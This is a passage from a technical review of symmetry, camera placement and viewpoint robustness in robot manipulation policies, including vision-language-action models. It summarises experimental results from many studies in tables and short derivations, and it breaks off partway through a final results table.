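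Re-encoding alone did not match the fully equivariant network. Re-encoding guarantees symmetry only when the whole scene moves, including the gripper. If a mug turns while the gripper stays still, the wrist image changes, and an ordinary encoder has to learn what the turned mug looks like. An equivariant encoder already has the rotated filters. However, some of its 9-point gain may come from its larger output, since it passed 1,024 numbers to the rest of the policy and the ordinary encoder passed 64. Pretraining helped more than symmetry did, adding over 10 points before frame averaging added another 4.

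The policy with frame averaging took about twice as many GPU hours to train as the original diffusion policy, but half as many as the fully equivariant policy that used ordinary images. Wang and colleagues did not test the frame-averaging policy on a physical robot. They report each policy's best result from 60 evaluations during training, which probably makes every method look slightly better than it is.

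### Tilted cameras and false symmetries

Rotating the image is equivalent to rotating the scene only if the camera looks straight down. If the camera is at an angle, rotating the objects on a table changes their shapes in the image, whereas rotating the image also tilts the table. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, call image-rotation symmetry an extrinsic constraint in such cases, because it relates real observations to images that never occur in the task. They distinguish it from an incorrect constraint, which relates two real observations that need different answers.

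Extrinsic constraints often helped. In five manipulation tasks with an angled camera, the equivariant network outperformed ordinary networks with crop or shift augmentation. The equivariant network's performance declined as the camera moved down from directly overhead, most sharply between 30 and 15 degrees above the horizontal, while an ordinary network's performance stayed about the same at most angles.

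An incorrect constraint limits the best possible performance, however much data there is. If a network must give the same answer to a set of inputs, it can do no better than choose the most common correct answer in that set. In one experiment, a network saw two pictures of three toy ducks and had to say which of eight rotations separated them. The researchers reversed the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Turning both pictures can swap left and right, but the network had to ignore such turns, so it could be right only half the time for six of the rotations. The other two, 0 and 180 degrees, are their own reverses. The highest possible accuracy was therefore

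2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × ½ = 62.5%,

and the experiment matched it. Augmentation with rotated images nearly equalled the equivariant network when the constraint was extrinsic, and it also reduced accuracy when the constraint was incorrect. Using augmentation instead of a special network does not remove the need to choose the right symmetry.

A similar limit applies to policies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, trained robot policies whose actions had to flip whenever the image flipped. This constraint is correct for stacking two objects, but not for sorting, where the red cube always goes left and the yellow triangle right. If a fraction c of the episodes are stacking, success can be at most c + (1 − c)/2, or 75% for an even mix. The constrained policies came close to this limit, while a network without the constraint did about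 equally well for every mix.

The same study shows that an extrinsic constraint can also hurt performance. The researchers marked the two sides of the sorting area with different shades of grey, so that a flipped image no longer looked like a real one. The constrained policy could now succeed in principle, but it had to learn which shades belonged to which side, whereas the ordinary network could use left and right directly. The constrained policy succeeded in 71.5% of tests, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary one.

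### Constraints that can give way

Most real tasks break a symmetry only in places. Suppose a wall blocks one of four moves that would be equivalent without it. A model with four-fold symmetry has to treat all four alike, so its best compromise is to predict a one-in-four chance of being blocked for each. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, show how such a local error spreads. Value estimates build on the estimates for later states, so if δ is the largest error in a single update, the errors can add up to

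δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

With a discount γ of 0.99, the final error can be 100 times δ, even in states far from the wall.

Their method trains two models to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where their predictions differ more than usual, the method treats the symmetry as broken and uses an unconstrained policy and value estimate; elsewhere it uses equivariant ones. In grid, walking and manipulation tasks, this outperformed both strict equivariance and earlier methods that loosened the constraint everywhere. But the policies received states instead of images, so the experiments do not test the tilted-camera case.

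Other methods use a penalty instead of a strict rule. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also learns the transformations and penalises value estimates that are inconsistent with them. The designer then doesn't have to specify the symmetry in advance, but the value estimates are no longer guaranteed to respect it exactly.

*Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) compared augmentation with a penalty on four robot tasks. Adding mirrored experience alone was ineffective, but with a corrected update rule it worked better than the penalty. A real four-legged robot, which was not perfectly symmetric, then climbed boxes in front of and behind it in nearly the same way.

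### Choosing between the three routes

| | Re-encoding | Symmetric network | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | The anchor's position, and its heading if the view turns, at every step | How the transformation changes observations and actions | The same, but only during training |
| Guarantee | Exact for any network, if the anchor is exact and no other input reveals the frame | Exact for the chosen transformations, if every layer respects them | None |
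| If the symmetry is false | Merges situations that need different actions | Forces one rule on situations that need different ones | Pulls the policy towards a compromise, but more weakly |
| Main cost | Lost information and errors in locating the anchor | Special layers or several passes per image, and slower training | Extra training and changes to some algorithms |

Re-encoding can produce the same kind of policy as a symmetric network, since rotating the view to the agent's heading and then rotating the chosen action back also makes the whole system equivariant. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) notes that when a symmetry can be factored out of a problem this way, every learning algorithm benefits. But re-encoding requires the program to find the heading in each observation, so a symmetric network, which doesn't need one, is more suitable for a table of scattered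 objects with no obvious front.

Neither guarantee covers transformations that the designer left out. In *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (2026), a robot policy with built-in rotation symmetry could draw rotated versions of the letters it had learned, but failed when the letters also changed size. Building scale symmetry into the network fixed this. Augmentation is easier to extend to changes such as new colours, which are hard to build into a network as symmetries.

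None of these studies trained the same policy by each route separately, so they do not establish a general ranking. Policies can also combine the routes. *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* uses the gripper's frame to handle shifts and the network to handle 3D rotations. The most successful policy in the 2025 guide used all three routes, with relative actions, frame averaging over eight rotations, and random crops during training.

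## Robot experiments on camera placement

A program that centres an image on a robot's gripper has to know where the gripper is. A camera on the robot's wrist removes this requirement because it moves with the gripper. In 2022, Hsu and colleagues tested whether camera placement changes what a policy can transfer. They compared a wrist camera with a fixed external camera, keeping the task and learning algorithm the same.

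### What each camera leaves out

A wrist camera physically performs centring and cropping, two of the re-encodings used in grid games. Its mount keeps the gripper in the same place in every image, and its limited field of view shows only what is near the gripper.

If the gripper and a cube both move 20 cm to the left, the cube looks the same in the wrist camera's image, but both objects are in new places in the external camera's image. The same is true if the table, cube and gripper all rise by 5 cm. A distractor at the far end of the table appears in the external image but not in the wrist image. A policy that receives only the wrist image doesn't have to learn to ignore any of these differences.

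In the external camera's image, the cube and goal stay in the same place when only the gripper moves. A new table texture appears in both cameras' images.

The wrist view was only approximately invariant. Most of Hsu and colleagues' policies also received the gripper's position relative to the robot's base, which changes when the scene moves. In the main experiments the gripper could not rotate, so a direction in the wrist image always corresponded to the same action.

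### Grasping a cube in simulation

A simulated arm had to pick up a particular cube from a table. Separate experiments tested three changes:

- **Table height:** the policy trained at one height, then faced tables 5 or 10 cm higher or lower.
- **Distractors:** the policy trained with one red, one green and one blue distractor cube, then faced other combinations and colours.
- **Texture:** the policy trained on five table textures, then faced 20 new ones.

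Hsu and colleagues used two main algorithms, DAgger and DrQ. DAgger is a form of imitation learning in which an expert labels the states that the learner itself visits. DrQ is the reinforcement learning method with random shifts. The table gives average success under the changed conditions.

| Algorithm | Wrist camera | External camera |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger (imitation) | 92.2% | 64.4% |
| DrQ (reinforcement) | 94.7% | 46.6% |

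The DAgger result is the clearer evidence about transfer, because policies with either camera did about equally well in training. With DrQ, the external view also made learning harder. In the distractor experiment, the policy with the wrist camera had finished learning before the one with the external camera made any significant progress, so part of the 48-point difference comes from a failure to learn the task at all.

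Hsu and colleagues report that the wrist view reduced failures by 92% with DAgger and 99% with DrQ. These figures come from the middle half of the results, which leaves out the worst runs. The averages in the table give reductions of 78% and 90%. Both sets of figures use the three best test scores from each run, so they are somewhat optimistic for both cameras.

A third algorithm, adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, and rewards the policy when the two look alike. An irrelevant difference between the demonstrations and the training scene can ruin this reward. When Hsu and colleagues changed the table height after recording the demonstrations, policies with the wrist view were barely affected, but those with the external view did far worse.

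They also trained DrQ without its random shifts. Learning then failed to converge with either camera, although the policy made more progress with the wrist view in two of the three experiments. The agent-centred view therefore did not replace augmentation in helping the policy learn. Because neither policy learned the task, the experiment cannot show whether augmentation improves transfer with the wrist view.

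### Grasping a sponge with a real robot

Hsu and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train policies for a real arm on 360 demonstrations of picking up a sponge among other objects. Policies with either camera succeeded in 85% of trials under the training conditions. The table gives success rates under changed conditions, each from 20 trials.

| Change | Wrist camera | External camera |
|---|---|---|
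| Table 5 cm lower | 50% | 10% |
| Table 2.5 cm lower | 80% | 60% |
| Table 2.5 cm higher | 85% | 35% |
| Table 5 cm higher | 65% | 0% |
| New distractors, set 1 | 55% | 40% |
| New distractors, set 2 | 55% | 10% |
| New distractors, set 3 | 45% | 20% |
| Blue floral texture | 50% | 5% |
| Green watercolour texture | 25% | 15% |
| Rainbow floral texture | 10% | 5% |
| **Average** | **52.0%** | **20.0%** |

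Both policies performed equally well in training, so easier learning cannot explain the difference. The results also fit the geometry of the wrist camera's view. The wrist policy did best with new table heights, averaging 70%, and worst with new textures, which remain visible to its camera, averaging 28%. The distractors were in the same bin as the sponge, so they probably often came into the wrist camera's view.

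The advantage with textures is less certain. For the green texture, the difference between 25% and 15% is only two trials. Even with the wrist camera, the failure rate rose from 15% in training conditions to 48%.

### When the wrist camera cannot see the target

A wrist camera can also fail to show an object the robot needs to find. Hsu and colleagues studied this with six simulated robot-arm tasks adapted from the Meta-World collection. In two tasks, pressing a handle and pressing a button, the target stays largely in view. In two others, moving a ball into a goal and inserting a peg into a box, the goal becomes harder to see as the gripper approaches the ball or peg. In the last two, the target starts to the left or right of the gripper, out of view. The starting images for left and right are indistinguishable, so the policy cannot determine which way to move.

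Each task was tested with objects outside the region used in training. Policies transferred better with the wrist view than with the external view in the first four tasks, and worse in the last two. In the hardest peg task, the policy with only a wrist camera eventually had some success in training by "zooming out" to see more.

Giving the policy both cameras solves the visibility problem but can bring back overfitting. In the last two tasks, policies with both views transferred much better than policies with either view alone. In the first four, adding the external view reduced transfer, substantially in the button task and the easier peg task but only slightly in the other two. The policy can solve the training arrangements using cues in the external image, and ordinary training doesn't discourage it from doing so.

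### A bottleneck on the external view

Hsu and colleagues therefore kept both cameras but limited how much information the policy could take from the external one. Each camera has its own encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers. The wrist encoder is unchanged. For each number in its list z₃, the external encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the policy receives a random draw from that distribution. The training loss is

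critic loss + β · KL[p(z₃ | o₃) ‖ N(0, 1)],

where o₃ is the external image and N(0, 1) stands for independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. This is called a variational information bottleneck. For each number in the list, the KL term equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then z₃ is pure noise. The encoder could indicate which side the peg is on by outputting μ = 2 for left and μ = −2 for right, with σ = 1, which gives a penalty of 2. A more precise signal with σ = 0.1 raises the penalty to about 3.8, and describing the table's texture as well would raise it further. Training keeps information from the external image only if it reduces the critic's error by more than the penalty it adds, weighted by β.

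The table gives average success on new object positions across the six tasks.

| Cameras | Success |
|---|---|
| Wrist | 69.6% |
| External | 55.6% |
| Wrist and external | 67.4% |
| Wrist and external, bottleneck on external | 84.4% |
| Wrist and external, bottleneck on both | 51.8% |
| Two external, bottleneck on one | 40.6% |

Adding the bottleneck to the external view reduced failures by 64% compared with using both cameras without it. This figure again uses averages over the middle half of the results; with plain averages, the reduction is 52%. A bottleneck on both views did worse, partly because no run learned the hardest peg task. Replacing the wrist camera with a second external camera did worst, so having two views and a penalty does not by itself explain the gain.

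The policies with a bottleneck had one advantage in this comparison, because Hsu and colleagues chose β using a sample of the new object positions, though they measured final performance on a separate sample. Someone who doesn't know how conditions will change could not tune β this way.

### Wrist cameras in newer policies

Later studies also found that a wrist view helps, though most of the evidence comes from tests under training conditions. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) found that a wrist camera made a real robot's policy more robust to new object positions and table heights when the policy was trained from scratch. Training data that varied more in those factors still helped, even with the wrist camera.

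*TAVIS* (2026) retrained several imitation policies without their wrist cameras. Average success on a set of tasks fell from 47.1% to 27.5% when the remaining camera was on the robot's head, and from 38.8% to 22.5% when it was fixed. The only exception was a diffusion policy with a head camera, which did equally well without the wrist cameras on one of its tasks. Each condition had only one training run.

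Other studies leave the policy unchanged and alter its images. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies with a wrist camera and an external camera on seven simulated tasks. Blacking out the wrist image reduced success by 56.2 percentage points. Shifting the target by 10 cm in the wrist image, without moving the actual target, reduced it by 33.3 points. The second test is more informative, since a policy might fail with a black image only because its training data contained none.

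Jiang and colleagues also trained policies on images that were inconsistent between the two cameras. Differences in colour or background had little or no average effect. But when the target was displaced by 10 cm in both views, success was 3.3 points lower if the two displacements were at right angles than if they were in the same direction. The policies evidently combined positions from the two cameras, so a mismatch in position between the views can lower success even when the error in each view stays the same size.

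A policy can also score well after the external camera moves just by relying on its wrist camera, which hides its weakness with external views. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, tested a policy based on a pretrained video model after moving the external camera. It succeeded in 80.5% of trials with both images, 66.6% with the external image blacked out, and 0.2% with the wrist image blacked out. Moving the external camera lowered the success rate by 67.2 points for a version trained with only that camera and by 19.0 points for the version with both.

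The stability of the wrist view depends on how the camera is mounted. *WARP-VLA* (2026) found that existing policies performed substantially worse when the wrist camera was moved to an unfamiliar position.

### When a second view is worth adding

The evidence on adding an external view is more mixed, as Hsu and colleagues' results would suggest. In *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a real two-armed robot to put away objects, nest baskets and place plates in a rack. They fine-tuned the same pretrained policy on 800 demonstrations per task, with wide or narrow wrist views and with or without a fixed camera at head height. The table gives the completion rate averaged over the three tasks, with ten trials per task.

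| Wrist view | No head camera | Whole head image | Cropped head image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 63% | 73% | 87% |
| Narrow | 27% | 33% | 57% |

Wide wrist views raised completion by 30 to 40 points, whichever head image the policy received. Adding the whole head image helped a little, and cropping it to the work area helped more. The crop is fixed to the table, so it removes irrelevant background without centring the image on the gripper.

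Duan and colleagues are more cautious about the head camera than these averages suggest, because their main score also rewards quick, clean execution. With wide wrist views, adding the whole head image raised completion but lowered the average score from 70.4 to 64.7. In the basket task, the cropped head image helped the robot locate the baskets at all four wrist-view widths tested, but at the two middle widths the robot took longer and its score fell. The results for individual tasks are noisy. With narrow wrist views, the cropped image reduced completion of the first task from 60% to 30%, a difference of three trials.

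The best width also depended on the amount of training data. In putting away objects, the wide wrist view had a clear advantage only with 800 demonstrations, not with 50 or 200. A wider view covers more of the scene, but the policy has to learn which parts to ignore.

A policy can sometimes get part of a wrist camera's benefit by processing an external image. *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a policy that extracts image features along the gripper's path in an external view. Adding a wrist camera raised its average success rate only from 82.5% to 83.4%, helping in some tasks and hurting in others. The policy in *FoveaVLA* (2026) predicts which part of the external image to enlarge next. It succeeded in 70.8% of trials without a wrist camera, compared with 52.1% for a different policy that had one. These results suggest that much of the wrist camera's benefit comes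 from a close view that follows the action.

### Which visual changes do the most damage

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a robot with cameras in its head, changing one factor at a time. The policy had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations, all with the head at the same angle.

| Change | Success |
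|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractors | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |

Turning the robot's head reduced performance the most, even though the objects and the arm stayed the same. The order of difficulty partly reflects the training data, which included varied backgrounds but only one head angle. In simulation, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors, but camera position and table texture were still among the hardest changes.

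Combining two changes was usually no worse than making the harder one alone. For example, the success rate was 50.0% with a new table texture and new distractors, and 52.8% with the new texture alone. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs of changes had success rates within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone. This makes studies of single changes more useful, since their results are likely to hold when several things change at once.

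When Xie and colleagues increased the number of simulated training environments from 5 to 100, the largest generalisation gap fell from 0.4 to less than 0.1. Random crops also improved generalisation on the real robot, most of all to new camera angles and table textures. The researchers expected the improvement for camera angles but not for textures, since a crop does not change any texture.

*Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) also found that varying the camera during training helps. A policy trained with one camera succeeded in 54% of trials from that camera's position but only 7% and 5% from two others. A policy trained with five camera positions succeeded in 66% to 77% of trials from the same three positions. Its success rate from the original position was 68%, so the extra views helped it learn the task as well as cope with a moved camera.

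### Depth and point clouds

Another way to handle a moving camera is to convert its image into positions relative to the robot. This requires the depth of each pixel, which is its distance in front of the camera. For a pixel at (u, v) with depth d, the position relative to the robot's base is

p = R · d · K⁻¹(u, v, 1) + t,

where K describes the lens, and R and t are the camera's orientation and position relative to the base. Suppose a door handle is 0.6 m in front of the base. A camera 1 m behind the base measures a depth of 1.6 m, and one 0.4 m behind it measures 1 m. Subtracting the camera's distance gives 0.6 m in both cases. Doing this for every pixel produces a point cloud, a set of points in space. Moving the camera then changes which surfaces are visible but not the coordinates of the points that remain in view.

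*An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary images. A simulated robot had to open a cabinet door using two cameras behind its shoulders and one on its wrist. The shoulder cameras either stayed fixed or were placed randomly in both training and testing. The score is how far the robot opened the door, as a percentage of what an expert achieved.

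| Policy | Fixed cameras | Random cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, from images | 56.1 | 33.2 |
| ACT, from images | 58.9 | 39.2 |
| DP3, from a point cloud | 50.9 | 43.9 |
| New policy, with positions in the image | 59.1 | 39.5 |
| New policy, with positions relative to the robot | 69.1 | 64.4 |

The point-cloud policy lost only 7 points when the cameras were placed randomly, compared with about 20 or more for the policies that used positions in the image. But it had the lowest score with fixed cameras, even though it received a perfect outline of the cabinet. Nakura and colleagues note that point-cloud methods usually discard fine detail to keep computation manageable, and that their encoders lack the large-scale pretraining available for image encoders.

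Their new policy keeps the images but uses depth to label each patch with its position relative to the robot. The last two rows of the table compare this with labelling each patch by its place in the image, with the rest of the network unchanged. Using the position relative to the robot raised the score with random cameras by 25 points. The network applies the label by rotating the numbers that represent a patch through angles proportional to its position. When it compares a patch with the gripper, the angles affect the result only through their difference, which depends on the offset between the two positions. This is the relative encoding from the experiments with coordinate lists, applied inside a network that reads images.

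Simply giving the policy information about the camera was less effective. The score with random cameras was 39.5 when each pixel came with the direction of its line of sight, and 52.8 when the scene was redrawn as if from fixed virtual cameras. When the shoulder cameras moved to angles outside the training range, the new policy's score fell from 64.4 to 51.4, but it still did better than both of these methods.

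All these methods require the camera's position, and most also require depth. In simulation, the new policy tolerated the calibration errors that Nakura and colleagues expect on a real robot, about 1 cm and 1 degree. Its performance fell as they added noise to the depth measurements, but they had trained it on noise-free ones.

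## Tests of pretrained robot policies under moved cameras

Most of the policies described so far learned a few tasks from a limited set of images, so their dependence on the camera could be due to a lack of data. Vision-language-action models help test this explanation because they learn from far more images before they are adapted to a task. Since 2025, several groups have measured how moving the camera affects these models.

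### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers start with a vision-language model, a large network pretrained on internet images and text, which can already connect the word "mug" to a picture of one. They add a component that outputs robot actions, train the combined model on demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a common design. The vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, uses its internal states to produce a short sequence of actions. Many action experts learn by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated action x with random noise ε,

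xₛ = (1 − s)ε + s·x,

where s runs from 0 to 1, and teaches the expert to output the velocity x − ε. Suppose the demonstrated movement is 5 cm and the noise is 1 cm. Halfway between them, at 3 cm, the correct velocity is 4. When the policy runs, it starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity, so two half-steps of 2 cm each take it from 1 cm to 5 cm.

Pretraining could well make the encoding unimportant, because a model trained on so many camera views might learn to infer where the camera is. Internet photographs and robot datasets both show objects from many angles. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, count 1,417 external camera viewpoints in DROID, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. However, the demonstrations used for fine-tuning often come from a single camera position, and the model could come to depend on it.

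### Ten models on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It varied the layout of the objects, the position of the external camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and the noise in the image. The table gives success rates for the original tasks and two of the seven changes.

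| Model | Original | Camera moved | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-Fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 92.4% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 90.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 97.6% | 57.9% | 83.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 80.0% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 4.0% | 50.5% |
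| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 25.3% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 14.5% |

Of the six models that started with success rates above 90%, three fell below 20% when the camera moved, and the other three still succeeded in almost 60% of trials. One of the three that fell furthest had no wrist camera. Fei and colleagues summarise the results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, which describes the worst cases.

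Many of the camera changes are also larger than "modest" suggests. According to Huang and colleagues, the camera may move up to 75 degrees around the scene, up to 15 degrees upwards, or out to as much as twice its original distance, or it may turn up to 10 degrees on the spot.

The other tests also suggest that the models had memorised positions. Five of the models did only slightly worse when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, but much worse when the target object was moved. In a separate test of OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes lowered performance more than they would have if the effects of each change were independent. This suggests that a 2023 finding by Xie and colleagues, that a pair is usually no worse than the harder change alone, does not hold for every policy.

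### A file name in the prompt

*Homeward* (November 2026) traced much of π0's poor result to a flaw in the test. The software released with LIBERO-Plus builds each instruction from a file name, so in the camera tests it adds text such as "view 0 0 100 2 352 initstate 0". π0 succeeded in 14.8% of the camera tests with this text and in 68.0% with the ordinary instruction.

The extra text had less effect on the other models in the comparison. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's score rose from 58.2% to 62.5%, and the score of π0.5, the successor to π0, rose from 69.4% to 76.5%. No corrected scores are available for UniVLA, NORA or the other models near the bottom of the table, so the original figures may also overstate how sensitive they are to the camera.

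Moving the camera still reduced performance substantially. With the ordinary instruction, π0 succeeded in 84.6% of camera tests on one set of tasks but only 44.9% on the set with the longest tasks.

### Images in the camera's frame, actions in the robot's

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much steeper fall on a different benchmark. π0, trained on a single external view of simulated tasks, succeeded in 65.3% of trials from that view and in 6.3% after the camera rotated by 15 degrees. There was no wrist camera, so the policy had no unchanged image to rely on.

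They attribute the fall to a mismatch between two frames of reference. The image shows the scene from the camera's position, but the model outputs movements relative to the robot's base. If Δp_c is a movement in the camera's frame, the same movement in the robot's frame is

Δp_b = R·Δp_c,

where R is the rotation between the frames. R is not part of the input. With one fixed camera it never changes, so the network can absorb it into its weights, and moving the camera makes the learned value wrong.

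Suppose the gripper has to move 10 cm towards a cup that appears directly to its right in the image. In training, "right in the image" always meant the same direction for the robot. After the camera turns 15 degrees, the cup is 15 degrees away from that direction. A policy that moves 10 cm in the old direction ends up 2 × 10 × sin(7.5°) ≈ 2.6 cm from the cup, which is enough to miss a handle. After a 75-degree turn, it would end up 12.2 cm away, further than when it started.

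This explanation is probably incomplete, because a policy keeps receiving new images and can correct itself. A second movement with the same 15-degree error would leave it only 0.7 cm from the cup. An error in direction alone therefore seems too small to reduce success from 65.3% to 6.3%.

Another experiment suggests that a policy can also fail because it has learned to depend on how objects look from the camera's original distance. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on one external view, with the wrist image masked. The policy succeeded in 91.1% of trials from that view, but in only 1.1% of the tests that changed the camera's distance. Moving a camera straight back leaves every direction the same, so R stays correct, but objects look smaller and appear in different parts of the image.

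### Actions in the camera's frame

One remedy is to re-encode the actions rather than the images. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to output movements in the camera's coordinate frame, then used the camera's calibrated position and orientation to convert them into robot movements. This resembles the relative actions that helped diffusion policies, except that the movements are defined relative to the camera instead of the gripper.

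In simulation with randomly positioned cameras, expressing actions in the camera's frame instead of the robot's raised success from 45.2% to 53.2% for a version with continuous actions and from 38.6% to 52.4% for a version that chose from a fixed set of values. On a real robot, over 15 tasks with ten trials each, camera-frame actions raised success from 58.0% to 68.0% with the training camera and from 41.3% to 54.0% with a new camera nearby. Changing the camera lowered success by 14.0 points with camera-frame actions and 16.7 points with robot-frame actions, so most of the benefit was better performance with both cameras.

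Li and colleagues developed CamVLA, which needs the true camera position during training but no calibration afterwards. It outputs a movement in the camera's frame and estimates the camera's position and orientation from the image. They trained on simulated views 15 degrees apart and tested on views in between. CamVLA raised π0's success rate on the unseen views from 33.2% to 51.4%, and that of GR00T N1.7, another pretrained policy, from 28.4% to 38.4%.

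These gains also come mostly from better performance on the training views. On the better of the two neighbouring training views, π0 averaged 36.5% and CamVLA 54.4%. Moving to unseen views lowered π0's average by 3.3 points and CamVLA's by 3.0.

In the real-robot test, training used five cameras, three of which were then rotated around the robot's base. Each number in the table comes from 300 trials over five tasks.

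| Policy | Training position | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

CamVLA helped π0 at every camera angle. With CamVLA, π0 still lost about 50 points between the training position and 15 degrees, slightly more than without it, but it kept 37% of its performance rather than 25%.

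Errors in estimating the camera's position and orientation explain little of this loss. At 15 degrees, the estimated position was off by 27 cm on average, but the same offset applies to the start and end of a relative movement and cancels out. The estimated orientation was off by 9.4 degrees, which Li and colleagues consider tolerable for a policy that keeps correcting itself. In simulation, giving CamVLA the true camera position and orientation raised its success rate only from 51.4% to 52.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar images cause most of the remaining decline, which fits the result for a camera that moves straight back.

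### Giving the policy the camera's position

Another approach adds the missing camera information to the policy's input without changing the actions. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave the policy six extra numbers for each pixel, which describe the line in space along which light reaches that pixel. Computing these numbers requires the camera's position, orientation and lens parameters.

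Three policies trained on six simulated tasks, with varied cameras and no wrist view, all did better on every task with the extra input. Average success for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, rose from 31.3% to 43.1%, although this result comes from a single training run.

The same study found that policies without this input could partly infer the camera's position from the table and floor. When Jiang and colleagues moved the robot to a different place on the table in each scene, those cues stopped working. A standard imitation policy then did worse on all six tasks, and the extra input helped most in this setting. A policy can therefore seem to handle new camera positions in one laboratory because it infers them from the surroundings there.

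Nakura and colleagues did not find the same benefit. Their policy had a different design and also received the gripper's position. Its average score over three tasks with random cameras was 43.4 with these extra numbers and 44.1 without them. Their own labels, which give positions relative to the robot, raised the average to 63.5. Information about the camera may help little unless the network can easily combine it with the image.

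Some policies with built-in support for geometry or changing cameras narrow the gap. *G³VLA* (2026) adds geometric information to π0. After training on 16 views, it outperformed ordinary π0 by 3.0 points on those views and by more on eight held-out views. When the comparison left out some combinations of view and task, the gains were 2.4 and 7.3 points, respectively. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), a policy designed for changing camera arrangements lost 0.8 points when its four cameras moved to unfamiliar positions, while π0.5 lost 16.0.

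### Redrawing the image from the training view

A third remedy re-encodes the image before the policy receives it. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network to redraw each new image as it would look from the training camera. The policy needs no further training, but the method requires the positions and lens parameters of both the training camera and the new one.

Heo and colleagues moved LIBERO's external camera by small, medium and large amounts, up to 15 cm and 60 degrees.

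| Policy | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.4% | 72.2% | 45.0% | 69.9% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on varied views | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| π0.5, images redrawn | 96.4% | 94.8% | 92.5% | 94.5% |

Redrawing narrowed the gap in success rate between small and large camera shifts from 47 percentage points to 4. Fine-tuning on varied views narrowed it further but reduced success on small shifts. Redrawing also worked when the wrist camera moved, raising π0.5's success rate on the longest tasks from 28.6% to 88.6%.

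The redrawing network had an advantage in this test because Heo and colleagues had trained it on 491 simulated scenes with the same robot and workspace layout, though with different objects and textures. Redrawing takes about 37 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, and the network has to estimate the appearance of any surface hidden from the new camera.

*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a related method that converts the live image to a reference view recorded during calibration. On a real robot with a shifted camera, the success rate over four tasks was 85.0% with this method and 60.0% with π0.5, with 20 trials per task. In simulation, the method's advantage over standard training was larger with fewer demonstrations, presumably because a policy trained the standard way has to learn the effect of camera position from them.

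### Training for agreement between views

The last group of remedies leaves the encoding unchanged and trains the policy to respond the same way to different views of the same moment. This is closer to augmentation, especially the DrAC penalty, which discourages a policy from responding differently when an image is cropped.

Huang and colleagues rendered each moment of LIBERO's demonstrations from the usual camera and from a moved one. For the two images, the policy predicts velocities v₀ and v₁, and both should equal the target u. Training minimises

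½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ‖v₀ − v₁‖².

If m is the average of the two predictions and d is half their difference, this equals

‖m − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖d‖².

The extra term therefore adds no new target and only increases the penalty for disagreement between predictions. In their implementation, which averages the two terms over different numbers of values, it multiplies that penalty by about 2.8. For a target of 4, the loss rises from 1 to 2.8 if the predictions are 3 and 5, but stays at 1 if both are 5.

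The table gives results for π0.5 on the LIBERO-Plus camera tests, with the wrist image masked.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
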